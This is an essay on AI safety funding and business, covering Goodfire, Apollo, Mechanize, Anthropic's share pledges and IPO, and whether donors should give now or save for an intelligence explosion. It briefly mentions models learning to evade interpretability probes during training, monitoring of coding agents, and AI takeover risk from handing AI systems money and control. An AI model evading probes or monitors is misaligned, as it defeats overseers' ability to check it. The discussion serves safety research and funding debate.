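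A researcher whose team at Google DeepMind works on the subject defended such research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, arguing that nobody yet knows how often models evade probes in this way. If developers leave the probe unchanged during training, they can probably train a new one afterwards to check the model. Critics replied that labs would adopt a profitable technique first and look for the damage later. That risk is a reason to do the research, but also to worry about a company that needs to sell the results.

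The same discussion also covered how Goodfire could make money. The DeepMind researcher saw only about five possible customers for work on frontier training, and doubted that any would pay more than $25 million for methods it could rediscover itself. Five sales at that price would bring in $125 million, a tenth of Goodfire's valuation. One critic, by contrast, could not see how investors expected to profit except from frontier training. In a separate thread started by the LessWrong user themanxloiner, a critic understood McGrath to mean that he did not expect labs to use Goodfire's techniques to train frontier models, and was partly reassured.

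Later that year, OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times about buying it, while their staff were trying to explain the summer's security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The price they discussed was at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable without being acquired.

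Instead, Goodfire agreed to place researchers inside OpenAI, mainly to help monitor and debug training runs. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The agreement doesn't confirm the critics' fear, because monitoring a training run is different from rewarding a model for satisfying a probe. But the critics were right to expect that frontier labs would want help with training.

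### A nonprofit becomes a company

Apollo was a nonprofit funded by donors, including Open Philanthropy, and is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. Apollo said that demand for its tests was growing and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. A new product team sells monitoring for coding agents, while donors still pay for Apollo's governance work and some of its research. The company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer, so investors did not get the results of past donations for free.

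Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for independent directors who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first independent director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Independent directors hold a third of the seats on a board of three or six, so the other directors can outvote them unless the company's rules give the independent directors extra powers.

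Luthien, another safety group that became a public benefit corporation, relies more on its founders to protect its mission. Their shares carry seven votes each, so if all other shares carry one, the founders keep a majority of votes as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. That control can protect the mission from impatient investors, but not from the founders themselves if they persuade themselves to adopt a more profitable one. The charter also allows for a mission guardian on the board, but Luthien has set no deadline for appointing one.

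Supporters of safety companies say that being a company brings scale, staff and access. Hobbhahn expected that an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that venture capital would supply the money faster than donors would. Coefficient Giving's grants in 2026 suggest that donors can now give such sums too. The argument about staff is stronger, because a company, unlike a nonprofit, can offer its employees shares. *There should be more alignment-driven startups* adds that employees who get rich this way may fund safety work themselves.

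The argument about access is weaker, because Apollo probably did not need to become a company to get into OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month assessment that six Apollo staff began inside OpenAI in November 2026, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes two nonprofits, METR and Transluce. The terms of Apollo's assessment looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

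### Mechanize

In April 2025 three researchers from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data on AI progress, founded Mechanize, a company in the business that Hobbhahn warned safety testers about. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil set out to build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data that AI developers could use to automate the whole economy. A model might practise a software engineer's job in one of these workplaces, and training would reinforce the behaviour that earned high scores.

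All Global News' *AI Startup Aims to Replace Human Workers* lists Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and Patrick Collison among the start-up's investors. All three also backed Aschenbrenner's fund. Other investors include Jeff Dean of Google, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Marcus Abramovitch, an effective altruist who helps to run a cryptocurrency hedge fund. Effective altruists were therefore on both sides of the dispute.

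The founders expected automation to cause explosive economic growth, higher living standards and goods nobody can yet imagine. Besiroglu argued that wages could rise in jobs that complement AI, and that even if they fell, people would still have income from rents, dividends and welfare payments. Those sources of income would do little for people who own nothing and whose government does not share the gains. The founders thought full automation might take 10 to 30 years, according to *AI startup Mechanize aims to replace all professional roles*, but Besiroglu wanted it "as fast as possible".

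They have also argued that full automation will come whoever builds it. But people who worry about AI safety care about its timing too, because a delay gives researchers more time. Even if automation is inevitable, that doesn't justify a company whose purpose is to bring it about sooner.

Tech Edition (2025) reported that Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, respected the founders' work at Epoch but expected automation to be "a huge loss for most humans". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, took the launch as confirmation that Epoch's research was helping to make AI more capable. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Jeroen W feared that, as with Anthropic, people with ties to the movement had started a company that would end up speeding up AI.

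Donors objected because Open Philanthropy, a main funder of Epoch, had helped to pay Mechanize's founders while they studied what AI still lacked. Forum members were still arguing about this after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. One wrote that the founders had basically used its money to develop a start-up idea. When another asked for evidence that it had funded Mechanize, the only evidence given in reply was its support for Epoch.

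Epoch was already under suspicion when Mechanize launched. In December 2024 it had disclosed that OpenAI paid for one of its benchmarks, which OpenAI then used to present its o3 model. After the launch, one of Epoch's directors joked about getting "a comms crisis" for a birthday. The investment in Mechanize showed that investors will pay for the expertise people gain by producing Epoch's free data, even if the data itself may have no obvious buyer.

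A forum member also worried that people who are optimistic about AI can easily find business opportunities that depend on their staying optimistic. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil could now lose their company if they changed their minds about automation, though they may believe everything they say about it.

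## Anthropic's shares: pledges, matching and the 2026 stock market listing

Anthropic's employees also have a large financial stake in the success of AI, but about half of them have promised part of it to charity. The company adds its own shares to what they pledge. Its seven co-founders have also promised most of their holdings. At the price Anthropic set for its stock market listing in November 2026, these pledges and the company's match were worth more than 100 times what Stein-Perlman expects donors to give AI safety nonprofits this year. Most of the shares can't be sold until the spring of 2027 at the earliest.

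### From a share grant to a charity

Anthropic grants employees shares, which normally become theirs in stages as they keep working. Employees can pledge some of these shares to charity, and Anthropic matches the pledge. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one share for each one pledged by newer staff.

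Longterm Wiki dates the change to 2025 and reports that the company lowered the limit on matched pledges at the same time, from half of an employee's shares to a quarter. The most that matched pledges can secure for charity, including the match, therefore fell by three quarters, from twice the value of an employee's whole grant (0.5 × 4) to half of it (0.25 × 2).

The table tracks $1 million of pledged stock, about 12,050 shares at the offer price of $83. The sale price is the closing price on November 23, 2026.

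| Step | Value with a 3-for-1 match | Value with a 1-for-1 match | What binds the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee receives the shares | $1M | $1M | Nothing. She may keep them |
| She pledges them | $1M | $1M | She must give them to charity, but needn't choose one yet |
| Anthropic adds its match | $4M | $2M | The same pledge |
| A donor-advised fund receives the shares | $4M | $2M | She can't take them back |
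| The lockup ends and the fund sells at $87.64 | $4.22M | $2.11M | No deadline for selling |
| The fund makes a grant to a charity | Up to $4.22M | Up to $2.11M | No deadline for recommending a grant |

One employee wrote on LessWrong that they had made a legally binding pledge of half their shares to charities, the most the match covered. The employee later wondered whether this had been a mistake, because political donations might do more good and the pledge doesn't allow them. Early in 2026, a LessWrong writer who advises donors estimated that employees had pledged nearly all of these shares but had not yet moved them into the funds.

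Anthropic pays the match in Class N stock, according to Pollard. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing required before a company lists, explains that this stock has no votes but generally turns into ordinary voting stock when its owner sells it to an outsider. A charity therefore shouldn't have to accept a lower price for it. Anthropic's other shareholders bear the cost, because they end up owning a smaller percentage of the company. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes the large non-cash expense that resulted.

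Matching is unusual even among rich AI companies. The Verge's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* reports that OpenAI let staff donate shares about 18 months later than it had promised, and gave them little time to decide. It had used the promise to attract recruits.

Before the listing, some donors looked for ways to give without waiting for it. Manifold Markets' *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* uses the example of Alice, an employee who wants to give $100,000 immediately to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. She puts $25,000 of stock into a charitable account, and the match brings it to $100,000. Dave, a donor with cash, pays MATS $100,000 right away, and his charitable account receives the stock in return. Dave takes on the risk of holding the stock, which the proposal priced by valuing Anthropic at $60 billion. At the listing price, his account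 would hold $1.25 million, even if new share issues had halved its percentage stake.

### The February sale and the November listing

Employees first had the chance to sell shares on a large scale in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported on February 4 that Anthropic planned a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors buy staff shares at a set price. Later that month Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Less than two weeks later, it let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares.

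The LessWrong writer, who had some private information, put the actual sales at $5 billion, with a limit of $10 million per person. Employees' donor-advised funds sold only another $250 million in shares. Staff wanted the funds to sell more, but either Anthropic or the company running the funds had capped the amount. The $250 million equals about a sixth of what Stein-Perlman expects the whole field to receive this year, though the funds could hold the money or give it to any cause.

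On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sent regulators a confidential draft of its listing documents. It published the full filing on October 26 and set the price at $83 a share on November 18, above the $70 to $78 it had told investors to expect. The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. By the close on November 23, they had fallen to $87.64, 5.6 percent above the offer price.

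### Four pools of shares

Press reports combine the charitable promises in different ways. The best-known total, TechCrunch's estimate of $156 billion, includes the employees' pledges, the match and a new company-owned fund, but not the founders' pledges. It uses a share price of about $95 from the first day of trading. The table values all four pools at the same prices.

| Pool | Shares | At $83 (offer price, Nov 18) | At $95 (during trading, Nov 19) | At $87.64 (close, Nov 23) | When the shares can be sold |
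|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge of 80% | 1.35 billion | $112B | $128B | $118B | Some around mid-May 2027, the rest by November 18, 2027 |
| Employees' pledges | about 240 million | $20B | $23B | $21B | Mostly by mid-May 2027 |
| Company match | about 560 million | $46B | $53B | $49B | Probably the same as the pledges |
| Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million | $70B | $80B | $74B | No timetable |

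The lockups may end a little before their fixed dates, because Anthropic also tied them to its financial results. Most holders could sell after the company reports its results for the first quarter of 2027, and the founders could sell after it reports those for the third quarter.

The employee figures are TechCrunch's estimates, and the share counts in those two rows are calculated from them. By those estimates, a match of $53 billion on $23 billion of pledges averages 2.3 to 1, which implies that about two thirds of the pledged stock earns the 3-for-1 match and that most of the money comes from people who joined before 2025.

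Together the pools hold about 3 billion shares, or roughly 17 percent of the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports the company's figure as roughly 20 percent. The difference could mean TechCrunch underestimated what employees have pledged.

The Public Benefit Fund is the newest pool and the hardest to count as a donation. Anthropic announced it on October 18. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) observes that the public was turning against AI at the time. *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes the fund as a new entity within the company, and Anthropic owns all of it. The fund's shares won't belong to any charity until the fund gives something away, and as of late November Anthropic hadn't named the people who will decide what to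 give.

Anthropic's board can add another 2 percent of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises 50 percent above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported to be the offer price. The board could first do this at about $124.50 a share, when 2 percent would be worth about $45 billion.

### A promise the founders can revoke

Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The value of their pledges has grown quickly on paper. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that each founder was worth $3.7 billion, which would make the seven pledges worth about $21 billion. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the last private share price in October. By November 23, the pledges were worth about $118 billion, more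 than five times the January figure.

In its filing, Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders don't have to give by a certain date, and they haven't decided who will receive the money. Employees who pledged to get the match have therefore made a stricter commitment than a founder who has promised $16 billion.

Anthropic's founders have less reason than most founders to keep their stock. Founders often keep shares for the votes, but Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters through a single special share. Sataua explains that a founder keeps a say in how to use that share by retaining only 2 percent of their original stake. The founders could therefore give away the promised 80 percent without losing control.

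Earlier technology billionaires have a mixed record of giving. Bill Hewlett and Bill Gates set up very large foundations, while Steve Jobs reportedly never took part in public philanthropy. Billionaires of their generation usually turned to charity long after their companies had listed, often in retirement. Dustin Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg set up their foundations sooner, around the time Facebook went public. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", but he expects AI donors to act more urgently because they see great danger and promise in the technology.

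David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy, but he thinks Anthropic's founders will eventually follow through. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a harsh critic of effective altruism, also expects Anthropic's staff to keep most of their promises. These precedents matter most for the founders, because employees made their pledges before they could sell their shares, in exchange for a match, which few people in earlier technology booms did. The remaining doubt about employees is when they will recommend grants, and to whom.

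If Anthropic collapsed, charities that had already received donations would also suffer less than they did after FTX's collapse. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who has given half his income for years, pointed out that Anthropic's staff earned their shares legitimately, so a bankruptcy court would have no reason to take the donations back. A falling share price could still shrink gifts that charities were counting on.

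### The donors' ties to effective altruism

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and Dario Amodei got to know each other as doctoral students on a drive to a fellowship event. Kaplan recalls that they spent the drive discussing how to find the charities that could do the most good. Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and the philosopher Amanda Askell, who works at Anthropic, later signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10 percent of their income. In 2019 Ben Mann, whom Transformer counts as a co-founder although he isn't one of the seven, published a post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist".

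Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. They were still a tiny fraction of the company, which employed 5,300 people by November.

The Amodeis have since distanced themselves from the movement. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum complained that for years the founders' only public comments about it had been to pretend not to know what it was. Critics think the distance is mostly for show. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) describes the newly rich staff as open effective altruists, people "hiding in plain sight" or people at least curious about the movement.

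The founders' statements about their money suggest priorities other than AI safety. Amodei announced the pledge in a January essay, citing his fear of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". In June his sister Daniela told Fortune (2026) that philanthropy was part of how the founders believed the company should operate. She was announcing Claude Corps, a $150 million scheme that places early-career workers in nonprofits to help those organisations use AI. Anthropic has also promised $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. It has given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. This political spending is the only part of the four sums that goes to safeguards, and it makes up about a tenth of the total.

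### How much might reach AI safety

Stein-Perlman made the most detailed public guess, in *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*. It multiplies each group's share of the company by the part of that share that Stein-Perlman expects to pay for good AI safety work:

| Owners | Share of Anthropic | Part that goes to good safety work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10% | 17% | 1.7% |
| Staff | 25% | 14% | 3.5% |
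| Outside investors | 65% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

For the investors' part, Stein-Perlman assumed that safety donors own 5 percent of the investors' shares and will donate 70 percent of those shares well. Stein-Perlman rounded the total down to 7 percent, which is worth about $105 billion at the listing price. That would fund AI safety nonprofits for 65 years at the 2026 rate. Stein-Perlman called the inputs quick guesses and told readers not to defer to them.

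The estimate for staff now looks too high. Stein-Perlman thought employees had pledged 65 percent of their shares, which would be about 16 percent of the company. By TechCrunch's later estimate, the pledges and the match together come to less than 5 percent of the company. To reach 3.5 percent, staff would have to direct at least three quarters of these shares to good safety work, or give away much more than they have pledged.

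If half of the pledged and matched shares went to good safety work, they would provide about $35 billion at the November 23 price. Even a fifth would provide $14 billion, enough to fund the field at its present level for nearly nine years. The founders would add about $25 billion if Stein-Perlman's estimate of 17 percent is right, but they have given little public reason to expect that much.

Earlier forecasts were far lower. One forum member expected Anthropic's wealth to produce between $250 million and $1 billion in donations altogether, most of it in the first few years. The February sale alone put the lower figure into donor-advised funds. Another member, writing when investors talked of a $60 billion valuation, assumed that:

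- founders and staff owned 30 percent of the company;
- half of those shares had vested;
- a fifth of the owners would donate;
- they would give away a fifth of their shares over four years.

That came to $90 million a year, or $360 million with a 3-for-1 match. If Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, the same assumptions give $2.25 billion a year, or $9 billion with the match. These sums cover donations to all causes, including global health and animal welfare.

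Safety advocates also disagree about whether the money will go to the right safety work. A critic of Stein-Perlman's estimate expects most of Anthropic's donors to fund inoffensive technical research of the kind AI companies already do, because the people who own most of the company's shares tend to hold views about superintelligence that make faster AI development seem desirable. A defender replied that Anthropic's leaders want AI to develop somewhat more slowly. The critic conceded that they may not favour speed for its own sake, but still doubted they would fund campaigns for a pause. The critic's prediction is plausible for the largest donors, since a pause would cost them a lot and most of them seem to think they can manage the danger without one.

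### Whether the donations justify the job

Someone earning to give at Anthropic could donate far more than Jason Trigg, the trader who gave half his salary to the Against Malaria Foundation, ever could have. Suppose an early employee received $100,000 of shares in 2022, when FTX invested at a valuation of $3.4 billion, and later share issues cut her percentage stake by three quarters. Her shares would have been worth $11 million at the listing. If she had pledged half, the 3-for-1 match would have brought the gift to $22 million. A programmer donating $150,000 a year would take 147 years to give that much.

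The case is much weaker for someone who joins now. If she receives $1 million of shares over four years and pledges the quarter that Anthropic will match, charities get $500,000, or $125,000 a year. She can also give more without a match, as a programmer at a bank could.

She is also easier to replace as a donor than Trigg was. MacAskill's argument assumed that whoever took the job instead would give little away, but about half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation programme. If the person she displaces would be as likely to pledge as the average employee, and would choose equally good charities, she adds only $250,000 to donations.

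Her work may also bring dangerous AI closer, and she can compare that harm with her donations only by making some very strong assumptions. Suppose that losing a year of preparation is as bad as losing 50 billion marginal dollars, the value Stein-Perlman put on a year of the whole nonprofit field's work. Suppose also that Anthropic's 5,300 employees are equally responsible for any speed-up the company causes, and that her replacement would do the job 80 percent as well.

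| Time by which Anthropic as a whole brings dangerous AI forward | Harm she adds | Donations she adds |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $1.9 million | $250,000 |
| Three months | $470,000 | $250,000 |
| One month | $160,000 | $250,000 |

The donations outweigh the harm only if the whole company's effect is less than about seven weeks and all of the money goes to good safety work. 80,000 Hours' test requires benefits of at least two to five times the harm. The early employee's $22 million would outweigh the harm from even a full year, but someone who joined when the company was small is responsible for much more than one part in 5,300 of what it did.

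Anthropic's plans make it hard to assume that its effect is very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core plan as using AI to build better AI, which the company expects to need to keep up with its rivals. He counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, nearly ten times what the listing raised. He also thinks the filing understates the danger. If Anthropic vanished, other labs would use some of the same chips and hire some of the same engineers. Its effect is therefore smaller than its spending suggests, but nobody has measured it.

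Anthropic argues that it would achieve little if it alone slowed down. It has written that it would expect to slow or pause if the other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that Wikipedia tries harder to get two dollars from a reader than AI companies do to rouse the world to stop the race. An employee who believes that Anthropic makes the arrival of advanced AI safer can justify the job without donations, but one who doubts this is relying on them. Her estimate of the harm will come partly from colleagues who own the same shares.

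The employee who described their binding pledge on LessWrong didn't think owning shares affected their judgement much. They had argued inside the company for steps that would cost it money, and couldn't recall thinking about their shares while doing so. They thought having friends in the industry and a secure, prestigious job was a far larger source of bias. A reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about the money is weak evidence that it had little effect.

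The employee also said that their own pledge hardly changed their reasons to want Anthropic to succeed, because colleagues who favored similar charities held far more stock. Even someone who gave up every share would know that each extra dollar on the share price adds about $3 billion to the four pools. The employee had once considered committing all their shares irrevocably, so that outsiders could see that at least one person at the company had nothing to gain. Another participant thought owning shares could help inside the company, since colleagues may listen more closely to someone who will lose money along with them.

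## Whether to donate now or keep the money invested

Most of the money that Anthropic's founders and employees have promised can't reach charities before the spring of 2027. Donors who already have cash, or shares they can sell, have to decide whether to give before that money arrives or keep theirs invested and give later.

Suppose that each dollar invested today grows to *R* dollars. Waiting is better if

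*R* × value of a dollar later > value of a dollar now

where the value of a dollar is the good that one more dollar does. If an investment triples while the value of a dollar falls by half, the donor gains by waiting, because each original dollar does 1.5 times as much good. If the value of a dollar falls by three quarters, the donor loses.

### Patient philanthropy

Effective altruists first debated this question over much longer periods. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’* is an interview with an Oxford economics researcher who studied the case for waiting a century or more. If $1,000 grows at 5 percent a year, it becomes about $17 million after 200 years. Investors earn a return for waiting because most people want their money sooner, so a donor who cares as much about future people as present ones can profit from other people's impatience. In blog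 posts in the early 2010s, Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher, had given another reason to wait: donors learn over time which gifts work best.

Waiting a long time to donate is risky because a government may seize the money, later trustees may spend it on something else, or civilisation may collapse. If the investment grows by 5 percent a year and a dollar does as much good next year as it does now, waiting another year increases the good the donation is expected to do only if the chance of losing the money in that year is below about 4.8 percent. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years probably thinks the risk is higher than that, so ordinary market returns don't give them a reason to wait.

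### Kaufman's case for giving early

Jeff Kaufman, who already gives away half his income, considered donating some of his savings as well in December 2025. He expected Anthropic's employees to give large sums to the causes he supports, so his own money would matter more before theirs arrived.

In his example, other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000. If he gives it all now, the charity gets $1.2 million and then $10 million. If he splits it evenly between the two years, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. The $100,000 difference adds 9 percent to this year's budget but only 1 percent to next year's. If returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good, the $100,000 would have to grow about ninefold in a year to do as much good later.

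Kaufman also knew from running a programme that organisations take time to grow. A gift that prepares a charity to use larger sums can therefore be worth more than the amount given. He wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it, and didn't want to repeat that mistake.

He was right about the money, and even underestimated how much there would be. When he wrote, traders on a prediction market expected Anthropic to list around June 2027, and investors were discussing a valuation of $300 billion. The company listed seven months earlier than that, at five times that valuation.

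One reader objected that big funders could see the same money coming and should already have moved their own spending forward, which would make early dollars no scarcer than later ones. Coefficient Giving has since done some of this by sharply increasing its AI grants, so early money for AI safety is now less scarce than when Kaufman wrote. Another reader doubted that the new donors would give quickly, since few people under 40 have given away tens of millions of dollars after a windfall.

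The argument is also weaker for work that Anthropic's donors are unlikely to support, such as campaigns for a pause. If money for that work will be just as scarce in 2028, a donor gains nothing by giving before other donors do. The donor may still want to give early, because a pause campaign that succeeds in 2028 may be too late.

### MacAskill's case for waiting

William MacAskill came to nearly the opposite conclusion for large donors. He now works at Forethought, which studies how society should prepare for advanced AI. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and his colleague Tom Davidson argued that donors should save most of their money to spend during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up its own development and progress becomes extremely fast.

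Davidson and MacAskill thought that donors who took such a future seriously could plausibly expect their investments to grow 10- to 100-fold, because the market didn't seem to have priced it in. Money donated later might also buy more. A charity that receives an extra $10 million today has to find, hire and train people, which can take years. If AI can fully replace human researchers, a donor could buy as much research as the money allows and direct it at computer security, interpretability or defences against engineered diseases. They also expected prices to change so fast that donors who adapted sooner than large institutions would find unusual bargains.

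They discussed several problems with this plan. Other people's new money might fund the best projects first, and a rush of spending might attract grifters. The donor's values might also change while waiting, though the donor could guard against this by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution.

MacAskill thinks small donors have much less reason to wait. Someone with $10,000 can give all of it to the best project available today, whereas someone with $10 billion would soon have to fund much worse ones.

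### One billion now or ten billion later

The funding platform Manifund replied in August 2026 with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. It accepted that AI investments might do very well, but pointed out that most future donors who expect rapid progress already own them, so their money would grow too.

In Manifund's example, a donor has $1 billion, which would make up half of all philanthropic funding this year. If the donor waits, the $1 billion grows to $10 billion. But other donors, who hold AI shares that they can't yet sell, will soon have $100 billion a year to give. If that amount also grows tenfold, to $1 trillion a year, the donor's $10 billion would be only 1 percent of that year's funding.

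The tenfold return doesn't affect this comparison, because everyone earns it. The donor's share shrinks because other people have added a hundred times as much money in the meantime.

Manifund assumed that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of the year's funding, which is close to assuming logarithmic returns. The table shows how much good the donor does by waiting, as a multiple of the good done by giving $1 billion now. In the square-root column, returns diminish more slowly, and quadrupling the budget doubles the good it does.

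| Other donors' giving in the later year | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns | No diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $990 billion (all of the expected money) | 0.01 | 0.4 | 10 |
| $100 billion (about a tenth of it) | 0.14 | 1.2 | 10 |
| $10 billion (about 1 percent of it) | 1.0 | 3.2 | 10 |
| $1 billion (no more than today) | 3.5 | 5.6 | 10 |

If returns to donations are logarithmic, giving now is better unless only about 1 percent or less of the expected money arrives. With square-root returns, waiting is better if less than about a seventh of it arrives. If returns don't diminish, waiting is better regardless of what other people do.

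Manifund's figure of $100 billion a year is at the top of the range that others expect. At an event in July 2026, recorded in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors held about $400 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10 percent a year, they would give $40 billion a year across all causes. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who spoke with him, thought annual giving could be far lower, because even wealthy people have typically given only 1 to 1.5 percent a year.

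The giving rate makes a large difference to the value of donating to AI safety now. Suppose a tenth of the new money goes to safety, on top of the field's present $1.6 billion a year, and that everyone's investments grow at the same rate. At a 10 percent giving rate, annual funding rises from $1.6 billion to $5.6 billion before investment growth, so under logarithmic returns a dollar given now does 3.5 times as much good as one kept for later. At 1.5 percent, funding rises only to $2.2 billion, and a dollar given now does 1.4 times as much good. If cheap AI labour made later dollars buy twice as much, as MacAskill expects it might, waiting would do more good at the 1.5 percent rate, but giving now would still do more at 10 percent.

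The tenfold return is also an assumption. When a reader questioned it, Manifund named Anthropic, Nvidia and Aschenbrenner's fund as obvious investments for people who expect powerful AI. The fund's losses in July show how risky such bets can be. The reader owned as many AI investments as possible but objected to treating their future returns as known, since anyone sure Nvidia would keep rising would buy more of it.

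### Money that arrives too late

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, rejects MacAskill's plan for a different reason. In a passage quoted in the comments on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, he argues that "the points of highest leverage will be gone" by the time the intelligence explosion happens. By then, he says, either people will be dead or will have lost control, or things will be going well and safety work will have plenty of money.

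High returns can make up for much of this risk. If money grows tenfold, and a dollar that is still useful later does as much good as a dollar donated now, waiting is better when the money has more than a 10 percent chance of still being useful. With a hundredfold return, the chance only needs to be more than 1 percent.

But the returns are likely to be highest in the same futures in which the money is most likely to be useless. Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that AI shares grow 18.5-fold if progress is fast and 1.5-fold if it is slow. Suppose also that money is certain to be useful if progress is slow but has only a 10 percent chance of being useful if it is fast. Multiplying the average return by the average chance would make waiting seem to do 5.5 times as much good as giving now (10 × 0.55). Multiplying the return by the chance in each case, and then averaging,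 gives the correct figure of about 1.7 (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 18.5 × 0.1).

Manifund also worries about control. MacAskill had suggested that donors could let an aligned AI run a foundation. Manifund replied that giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment looks a lot like letting AI take over. Donors would also need to know that the AI was aligned before trusting it with the money, and much of the work that safety donors fund is meant to find out how to tell.

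Manifund traced some of the disagreement between MacAskill and Mowshowitz to their goals. It said MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, the future could range from mediocre to extraordinarily good, and that steering it towards the best outcomes matters more than preventing extinction. A donor with that goal may have more to fund during the intelligence explosion, when people start making decisions about the longer term. Mowshowitz's objection is much stronger for a donor who mainly wants to prevent a disaster.

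### How much to spend before 2030

The two sides disagree less about how much to give than their arguments suggest. Manifund reports that MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give 5 percent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund prefers 30 to 50 percent. A donor with a budget of $1 billion would give $50 million under MacAskill's estimate and $300 million to $500 million under Manifund's preference, and would keep at least half in either case.

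MacAskill's figure is low even by the standards of cautious foundations. American private foundations have to pay out about 5 percent of their assets every year, or roughly 17 percent between August 2026 and the end of 2029. A foundation could get round this rule by paying the money into a donor-advised fund, which has no minimum payout.

MacAskill supports some spending now. He thinks there are good opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that the best may be gifts that help donors give more, and more effectively, later. Manifund answered that most ordinary grants already do this. An organisation needs time to work out what to do and to earn people's trust, and donors need time to learn from the grants they have made. One reader gave the example of research on growing crops under simulated nuclear winter conditions, where the crops need time to grow however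 clever the researchers are. MacAskill has the same worry, since his argument fails if donors can learn to give well only through years of experience that AI can't shorten.

Stein-Perlman's estimates help explain how the field can be underspending now and still have most of its money left for later. Funding AI safety nonprofits costs about $1.5 billion a year, and that cost grows 1.6-fold annually. If invested money doubles every year, the amount needed today to cover each year's funding is 80 percent of the amount needed for the year before. The total (1.5 + 1.2 + 0.96 and so on) can't exceed $7.5 billion, however long superintelligence takes to arrive, and Stein-Perlman expects more than $100 billion to become available. If investments grow only 1.6-fold a year, covering ten years of funding would require $15 billion today.

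Stein-Perlman also compared what an extra $1 billion in today's money would achieve at different times. Given to safety nonprofits now, it might cut the risk of an AI takeover by about 0.15 percentage points. If donors instead invest it and buy computing power for safety work during the intelligence explosion, it might cut the risk by 0.04 points, or 0.1 with better investment. Stein-Perlman calls these numbers unstable, and they can't settle the question. Still, a sensible rule based on them is to increase spending now until the next grant is no better than what the same money could buy later. That probably means giving more than MacAskill's 5 percent, but a very rich donor could reach that point with most of the money still invested.

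### Too few grantmakers and projects

Donors who want to spend faster still need projects worth funding. Nan Ransohoff, who runs a public goods programme at the payments company Stripe, estimated in the spring of 2026 that leading AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. According to Asterisk, that would support about 100 more organisations the size of GiveWell. *The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace* quotes her warning that without $50 billion of projects that appeal to these donors, "the dollars won't get spent", but disputes it and argues for changing how donors and projects find each other.

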